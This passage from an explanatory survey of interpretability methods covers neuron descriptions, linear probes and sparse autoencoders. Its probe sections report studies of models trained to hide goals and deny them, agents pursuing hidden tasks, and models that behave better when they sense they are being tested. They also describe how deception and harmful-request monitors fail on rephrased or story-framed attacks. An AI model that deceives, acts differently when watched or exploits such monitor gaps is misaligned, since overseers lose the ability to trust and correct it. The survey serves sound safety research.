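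As thezvi points out, the 90% figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023. The model, the unit, the tools and the standard for passing are all different. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but most of the uncertainty comes from what counts as "one main meaning".

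The description "a single job" can cover quite a lot. One neuron in the essay tracks the righteous feeling of someone whose bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. This is a single job in the sense that one sentence can describe it, although few people would have listed it as a concept beforehand.

Researchers must also choose how far below the strongest activations to look. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. A researcher who looks only at the strongest activations would describe the neuron as "the *Titanic*", while one who looks further down would need a broader description or a second function for the neuron. Cammarata says that weak activations mostly add related things and rarely make a neuron uninterpretable. He offers the 90% figure as a rough guide because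 early readers felt lost without a number.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He has a good case on the 90% figure, because a percentage of clean neurons means little until someone defines "job" in advance and has other people apply the definition.

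### Predicting a neuron from its description

A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour is useful whether or not it names a single concept, so prediction is a better test than counting the concepts a neuron responds to. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, reported on three kinds of test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

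They first tested how many activations the model needs. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, this would lower the typical probability of the correct next token from about 13.5% to 12.8%. The zeroed neurons change from token to token, so a neuron can be unnecessary in most text but important in a few passages. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This gives some support to Cammarata's emphasis on strong activations.

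Next they traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron's activation in those passages and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases where this wiring was similar. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping by wiring is better than grouping by topic because two passages that look unrelated to a reader may use a neuron in the same way.

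Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which another model used in three ways:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token | recovers 73% of the restorable damage from ablating it |
| Write new text that activates the neuron | stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens |

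The 95% accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems because random text is an easy comparison. "Places in the United States" would separate passages about Colorado from random text nearly as well as "Colorado" does. Accuracy on a balanced test can also be misleading about ordinary text, where strong firing may be much rarer. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage per thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. In a thousand passages, the judge would wrongly flag about 50 and correctly flag about one.

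Simulation is much harder to pass with a vague description. Tigges and colleagues switched off the neuron, which damages the model's predictions, then put back the activations that the judge had predicted from the description. The descriptions restored about 73% of the loss that could be restored, which would be about 0.0058 if the maximum were 0.008. To do this, a description has to predict when the neuron fires and roughly how strongly, and its errors matter more where the model depends more on the neuron's activation. The 73% applies only to strong activations and is a share of the restorable loss, so it does not mean that the descriptions capture 73% of what neurons do. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

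### What a neuron adds

These descriptions all concern what makes a neuron fire. A neuron also has an output vector, which stays the same whatever text activates it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows program, interprets neurons by their output vectors, using the Jacobian lens, a method for translating vectors inside a model into words. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in a passage about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes computer security with the Bible, and an automated description of what activates it does not mention John.

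A neuron's fixed output vector could still combine two unrelated concepts, in which case the neuron would add both whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap found such combinations in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them, which counts against an old worry that each layer might encode concepts differently.

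A neuron that promotes the token "John" in text about both password cracking and the Gospels has a single function if the goal is to explain next-token prediction. A safety team using it to detect password cracking, however, would get a false alarm every time someone discussed the Gospels. Looking at outputs makes many neurons easier to interpret, but researchers still have to work out when those neurons fire.

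Shone and Dunlap found that facts were spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many of them before the model got a fact wrong, though the neurons involved generally represented related concepts. Reading one neuron therefore explains only part of an answer, even when the neuron's meaning is clear.

### Small groups of neurons

If an answer depends on many neurons, researchers need to know how many, and whether a person could study them all. The usual alternative to studying neurons is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large set of features and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Researchers adopted this method partly because they expected circuits made of neurons to be too large to study.

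Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from learned features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. On questions like the Dallas one, the team found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state. This weakens the argument that researchers need learned features to get small circuits. But researchers selected these tasks, and grammar in particular may be unusually regular.

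Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups of related neurons without choosing the tasks themselves. They took ten million prompts, estimated which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B mattered most to each prediction, and connected neurons that kept appearing together. An algorithm divided this network into groups, which the researchers tested on new prompts. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction and removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers did not.

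Their clearest case is a group of six neurons that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but it becomes "crucial" when the six neurons are removed. When the researchers kept only these six neurons and four others that are active almost everywhere, out of the 86,016 in the same six layers, the predictions hardly changed.

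Ablating the six one at a time would not have revealed this, because removing any single one made almost no difference. The others compensated, like the backup components in the "Austin" example. This was true even of the one that could produce most of the group's effect alone.

Across all the new prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of cases, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They explained the contributions of at least twelve layers in 3.3% of cases. In an automated classification, the largest class of groups completes common phrases, while only 3.7% of groups retrieve information or carry out computations such as arithmetic. Shilov and colleagues point out that their method could have missed many groups, since it examines only the last token of each prompt and each run puts a neuron in just one group. The true share could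 therefore be higher than 10.3%, but so far reusable groups of neurons explain a minority of predictions, and those only in part.

### How many neurons a token needs

Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

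In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
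| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The largest Gemma 3 model thus needs nearly as many neurons for one token as GPT-2 XL has in total. Even if every one of those neurons has a perfectly clear meaning, a large model's computation may still be too long to read.

The researchers also question the 92.2% figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When the shared expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%, so the model is still sparse, but less so than the 92.2% figure suggests.

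Their other objection is that the router can make expert neurons look more selective by sorting the tokens that reach them. A neuron looks selective when its strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. When an ordinary clustering method sorted the tokens instead in two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. This may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, but the researchers have not run the check there. They also have not tested Cammarata's 90% claim, since their study measures how many neurons a model needs and not what the neurons mean.

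Nanda's deeper doubt is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they have missed nothing. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires in combination with one for socks. Labeling each neuron separately would not reveal this, because the meaning would lie in the combination.

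Cammarata answers that neurons constrain one another. As researchers work out more of them, each new explanation has to fit the neighbouring ones, as in a crossword, so understanding a whole network might be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety. He calls this hope highly speculative. Nobody has yet worked out enough of a large language model to see whether the task gets easier.

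Neurons may be useful for some practical purposes even when they are only partly understood. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, then tried them on safety tasks without further training. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In another test, they helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

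## Probes that test whether information is present

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts a property that a researcher chose in advance, such as whether a statement is true. The researcher doesn't need to know which neurons encode the property, because the probe can use all the activations at once. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method as simple and widely used, but devotes much of its review to the method's shortcomings. Probes have since moved from research into products, where they help catch dangerous requests.

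### Building a probe

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built probes to test whether language models represent the truth of simple statements. They filled in templates to get sentences such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and labelled each one true or false. They ran the sentences through LLaMA-2 models and recorded the residual stream vector at one layer for the punctuation mark that ends each sentence. They fitted a classifier to 80% of these vectors and tested it on the other 20%, then on different kinds of statement, such as translations of Spanish words.

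The held-out data are essential because accuracy on the training examples is very little evidence that the information is present. A linear classifier with 5,000 weights can perfectly fit almost any labelling of 1,000 examples, even a random one.

The usual classifier is logistic regression. It takes the dot product of the activation vector $h$ with a learned direction $w$, adds a bias $b$, and turns the result into a probability:

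$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy between its predictions and the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. Suppose a probe for French has learned the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example and a bias of −1. At the point (3, 1), the dot product is 2.6, so the probe gives a probability of $\sigma(1.6)$, or 83%. At (−4, 3), the dot product is 0, so it gives $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%.

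A simpler method needs no fitting. It averages the activations of each class and subtracts one average from the other:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

A vector's score is its dot product with $\theta$, and the researcher sets a threshold between the two classes.

The difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions. Suppose a network represents truth along its first axis, at +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while an unrelated feature adds a random amount $s$ to both coordinates. True statements then lie at $(1+s, s)$ and false ones at $(-1+s, s)$. Since $s$ averages out, the difference of means is $(2, 0)$, which points along the truth axis. Logistic regression finds the direction $(1, -1)$, because $h_1 - h_2$ is exactly 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. It is the better classifier here, but its direction is 45 degrees away from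 the truth axis. When the test data resemble the training data, Marks and Tegmark score vectors with $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, where $\theta$ is the difference of means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class, but they keep $\theta$ itself as their estimate of the truth direction.

### Simple probes and control tasks

A more powerful classifier could also detect properties that don't lie along a single direction, but it may compute the property on its own. The network's first layer contains all the information in a sentence, in the sense that a large enough second network could compute anything from it, including whether the sentence is true. A high score would then reflect the probe's abilities.

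Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to tell the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. Nothing about language predicts these tags, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

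| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe scores 0.1 points higher on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random task. It uses its extra capacity almost entirely to memorise, which is the main argument for linear probes.

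Selectivity also has problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probed network had random weights, so selectivity depends partly on how easily a probe can identify each word from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control gives each word a single label, unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. A stricter control shuffles the labels between whole sequences, so that memorising a word doesn't help on new data. When *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for a task about odd and even counts, the control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

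The case for simple probes is also weaker when the goal is only to catch bad behaviour. A company that wants to block requests for malware doesn't care whether the network or the probe worked out that a request was for malware, and many recent monitoring probes are small neural networks themselves.

### Information that the network does not use

Even a linear probe that passes every control can find information that the network doesn't use. For example, if a network has activation $(h_1, h_2)$ and output $3h_1$, and $h_2$ happens to match the label, a probe can read the label from $h_2$ even though $h_2$ has no effect on the output.

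| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Label | Output | Output with $h_2$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The average activation is (0.5, 1) for label 1 and (0.5, 0) for label 0, so the difference of means is (0, 1). The resulting probe uses only $h_2$ and is always right. Ablating $h_2$ changes no output, because the network does not use it. A control task would not reveal that $h_2$ is unused, since the label is in the activations.

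Ablation can also make a property seem unused when the network relies on it. If $h_1$ also copied the label, ablating $h_2$ would still change nothing, even though the network's output would depend on the property through $h_1$. *Refit the Probe* warns against treating the ablation of a single direction as a test of necessity. Training a new probe after the ablation would show that the label was still available.

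Real networks show the same gap. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on tasks that did or did not require a linguistic property, such as verb tense, and probes found the property about equally well either way. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model picked the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. A probe on the final layer recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision model that counts objects. It found some activations that revealed the count but no longer affected the answer, and others that affected the answer although probes could barely read the count from them.

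Two probes can be about equally accurate even when one has found a much more influential direction. Marks and Tegmark added their truth directions to the activations of false statements and scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements like true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on statements about cities, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two classified the test statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, so the choice of method may matter less in larger models.

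A probe's direction can also mix information that the network uses with information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features from a sparse autoencoder. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's true-or-false answer. Ablating 16 features from both lists changed 13% of answers. Ablating 16 that were only on the probe's list changed 6%, still more than the 1% changed by ablating random features. When they chose the features using one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

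### Deception

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method for training a deception probe, which comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The researchers instruct a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then force it to begin the same factual statement in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the". They leave out the last five tokens so the probe can't rely on how the statement ends. Logistic regression then learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received.

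Researchers usually score deception probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. The original probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), but they also reacted to scenarios that were merely about deception. Other researchers found that the probes flagged fiction and role-play.

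Natarajan and colleagues tested the recipe on Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets covering different kinds of deception. The average AUROC was 0.689. On one dataset, where models are under pressure to contradict facts they have learned, it was 0.374, which is worse than guessing because honest answers tended to get the higher scores. Changing the pair of instructions affected the results far more than changing the layer or the training facts. The best single pair raised the average to 0.721, and choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, though they chose those pairs after seeing the results.

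Probes trained on part of each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So something in the activations separates honest responses from deceptive ones in those datasets, but it need not be deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found AUROCs above 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers of four Gemma 3 models. A judgement about deceiving someone would be surprising in such early layers, and the paper suggests that the probes may have been detecting the wording of the system prompt.

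Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, responded to these failures with more varied data. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of which contain a statement the model had reason to know was false. To monitor an AI agent, they inserted a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and ran the probe on both a "Yes" and a "No" answer. Subtracting one score from the other cancels out much of the bias from the surrounding text.

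On SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents pursue a hidden task alongside their official one, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model monitor, which read the agent's actions. The practical difference was larger, because at a 1% false alarm rate the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more harmful steps than a Kimi K3 monitor. But the monitors weren't given the agent's written reasoning, which might have revealed the hidden task.

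These agents' actions were visible in the transcript, so a careful reader could have caught them. A harder test used eight models whose training had given them a hidden goal and taught them to deny it. Such a lie can be worded exactly like another model's truthful denial. Probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and 0.63 on the model where they did worst. But a much simpler method did about as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the logits of the two possible replies. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for their most powerful probe.

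One of the eight models steered enterprise customers, but not free users, towards a fictional company. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, so an auditor who tested the model as a free user would have found almost nothing.

### Harmful requests in deployed systems

Probes appeal to companies mainly because they add little computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only a dot product. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

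One system protects Claude from attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations from all layers as the model writes, and averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. If the score is high enough, a classifier that uses more compute examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. It used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a full classifier on everything. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one serious vulnerability, but no method that worked on all eight test questions.

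The second stage makes the probe's mistakes much less costly. A probe that refused 5.5% of requests by itself would be unusable.

Google DeepMind had more trouble with new kinds of input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, where harmless tokens dominate the average. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. Taking the highest score from any short window avoids this problem, and their chosen probe missed only 3% of long attacks while flagging 1.2% of long harmless prompts. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The work informed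 the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

A probe can fail on long prompts because of how it combines its scores, but it can also fail because it has learned something other than what it was meant to detect. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate ordinary instructions from collections of harmful ones. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out examples from the same collections, but fell sharply on harmful requests from a different collection, in one case from 99.4% to 0.4%.

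To find out why, the researchers replaced the harmful content and kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled most of these harmless requests as harmful. When the researchers rephrased the same requests, accuracy recovered to 83–100%. Certain words also caused errors, such as "kill" in questions about how to kill a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data, which suggests that the datasets were easy to separate without understanding the requests.

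Language models may still represent harm. Harm and phrasing nearly always went together in the training data, so the probes could fit the data by detecting phrasing alone. Kramár and colleagues included harmless questions about cybersecurity in their training data for this reason. Marks and Tegmark similarly added statements with "not". Likely sentences about cities tend to be true, but "The city of Paris is not in France" sounds likely and is false, so a probe trained on statements with and without "not" can't succeed by detecting what is likely.

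### Awareness of being tested

If a model can distinguish tests from real use, its good behaviour in tests may not carry over, so researchers have looked for this distinction in activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could separate 200 real user prompts from 200 evaluation prompts in all six models studied. However, test questions and real requests differ in style, so the probes may have detected style instead. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) checked for part of this confound by comparing its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens.

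A strong signal doesn't show that the model acts on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found the distinction in 35 open models, usually most clearly just before the middle layer. But adding the direction at a single layer barely changed the behaviour of the three models tested this way. The paper suggests that an intervention must cover several layers to have an effect.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the testing report released with the model in 2026, describes both a probe and an intervention. The probe was the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that presented a situation as a test and on prompts that described the same situation without calling it a test. Matching the situations removes the most obvious confound, but Anthropic still found the probe noisy and only weakly correlated with its other tool, which translates activations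 into words.

That other tool, together with a check of what the model wrote, produced the card's main figures. In simulated scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model showed awareness of being tested in 7.6% of its turns, mostly without mentioning it, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In records of real coding work inside the company, the figure was about 0.3%. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5 still had significant awareness of being tested, which it did not always express.

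Anthropic took an earlier version of Mythos Preview and suppressed three directions, for being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed, by subtracting a small amount of each at every layer. As controls, it used directions from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing the awareness directions made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misbehaviour. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The model still misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without any intervention.

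The result is better evidence than a probe's accuracy that the model uses these representations, and it suggests that ordinary tests make the model look somewhat safer than it is. It isn't conclusive, because the directions could also represent something like general caution, which a control about trains would not detect.

### Choosing what to look for

A probe can find only what its labels describe. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, trained their probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, but not true statements that are misleading, which are a common way to deceive people. Training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable, because the model may learn to behave badly in ways the probe doesn't detect.

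Researchers also have to think of a concept before they can collect examples of it and train a probe. Nobody would have gathered labelled text for Cammarata's bargain neuron, for example, and a model's most dangerous property could be just as unexpected.

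## Sparse autoencoders and learned features

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Researchers train it on activations recorded while a model processes ordinary text. It learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector from only a few of them. If a model stores concepts as sparse, overlapping directions, the dictionary may recover those concepts, including ones nobody thought to look for.

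### The algorithm

The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list $f$ with one number per feature. The decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and $W_d$ usually has far more columns than $x$ has dimensions. For each feature, the encoder works like a linear probe followed by ReLU. The encoder subtracts the offset vector $b$, and the decoder adds it back.

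Training minimises a loss with two parts, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, keeps most features at zero. Ideally the loss would penalise the number of active features, but that number changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it. The penalty uses the total size of the features instead. Without it, an SAE could reconstruct its input perfectly with two features per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative values, and we would learn nothing from those features. The columns of $W_d$ must have length 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every $f_i$ and doubling every column.

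### Shrinkage in the pentagon

Suppose an SAE has correctly learned the toy model's pentagon of directions and uses them in both its encoder and its decoder, with $b = 0$. An activation of size 2 along direction A then gives these results:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 | −1.62 | 0.62 |
| After subtracting 0.7 | 1.3 | −0.08 | −2.32 | −2.32 | −0.08 |
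| After ReLU | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only A should be active. With ReLU alone, B and E would be active too, so the encoder needs a bias of about −0.7 to turn them off. This leaves only A active but lowers its activation from 2 to 1.3, an error called shrinkage.

Larger encoder weights could bring A's activation back to 2, but training with the L1 penalty would tend to shrink it again. With only A active at strength $f$, the loss is $(2-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 2 - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 1.4, the best value is again 1.3, where the loss is 2.31, compared with 2.8 at the correct value of 2.

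Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage in trained SAEs. They kept the decoder and the choice of active features fixed, then looked for the feature strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, these strengths were larger on average than those the encoder produced.

The penalty pushes an SAE toward the same error as the toy network, treating A and C together as B. When A and C both have strength 1, their sum lies exactly along B, with strength 0.62. The SAE can therefore rebuild the sum perfectly with B alone, for less than a third of the penalty of using A and C.

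### TopK and its relatives

Gao and colleagues avoided shrinkage by dropping the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values in $f$ and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. In the pentagon example, a TopK SAE with $k = 1$ recovers A at its full strength of 2. Researchers also choose the number of active features directly, instead of finding a suitable $\lambda$ by trial and error.

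But TopK uses the same number of features for every token, however much there is to represent. BatchTopK fixes the average over a batch of tokens, so one token can use more features than another. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that this gives lower error than TopK on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 32 active features. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each feature and leaves values above it unchanged. In the pentagon example, a threshold of 0.7 would also give 2.

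In large SAEs, many features also "die", meaning they stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could die this way. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by starting each feature with matching encoder and decoder directions, and by training dead features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

### From a one-layer model to Claude and open models

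Olshausen and Field proposed learning a sparse dictionary from data in 1996, and the idea became influential in image processing. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023). Anthropic reported extracting more than 4,000 features from that layer's 512 neurons.

It was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people actually used until May 2024, when *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had 34 million features, of which only about 12 million were alive. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic briefly released a version of Claude with this feature amplified, which kept bringing up the bridge. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues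 reported an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4.

By 2026, outside researchers could use ready-made features for many open models, though they can't examine the internals of Claude or GPT-4. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for browsing and testing these features, lists Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen Scope. It also has SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, a related kind of network that helps researchers trace circuits.

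In *SAE Interprets MoE* (November 2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs, each with about a million features, on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so the dot product that activates a feature splits exactly into one part per expert. For more than half of the features in each layer, only one expert typically supplied at least a fifth of the activation. One expert mainly drove features for Java, and another mainly drove features for front-end web code.

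### Labelling the features

An SAE does not label the feature directions it learns. Researchers label them much as they label neurons, using the passages where each one is most active. Zhuo and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 each feature's effect on the logits, which shows the next tokens that the feature makes more likely.

As with neurons, a label based on the strongest activations can mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the Golden Gate Bridge feature usually activates on text unrelated to the bridge. The name fits its strongest activations, but weak ones are far more common.

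In a common test called detection scoring, a language model reads a feature's label and judges which passages in a set activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used 100 active and 100 inactive passages per feature, so guessing should score about 0.5. Many labels were informative but far from exact. Across two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, the labels averaged 0.72, and a quarter scored below 0.62.

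Some tests give high scores to feature labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every use of "stop" scored well on an earlier automated test, because it covered all the real activations and the test gave little weight to false alarms. This problem matters more for larger SAEs, whose features are more specific.

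### Reconstruction and recovered loss

The simplest measure of an SAE's quality is the share of variance it explains:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always outputting $\bar{x}$. But a small error can matter a lot if it affects information the model uses. Researchers therefore also replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the middle of a run and measure the model's loss. They often report the percentage of loss recovered, where 0% is the loss with all the activations set to zero and 100% is the model's normal loss.

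This measure can greatly overstate how well an SAE preserves a model's performance. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with the rebuilt activations GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Both figures can be true because the measure's baseline, setting the residual stream to zero, does enormous damage. If zeroing raised the loss from 2 to 12, for example, recovering 98.2% of that increase would still leave the loss at 2.18, which is a large increase for a language model.

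Neither measure shows whether the features are the ones researchers need. Gao and colleagues therefore collected 61 classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, and checked how well the best single feature did on each. Larger SAEs generally did better, but the test depends on researchers correctly guessing which concepts should have a feature.

### The error that remains

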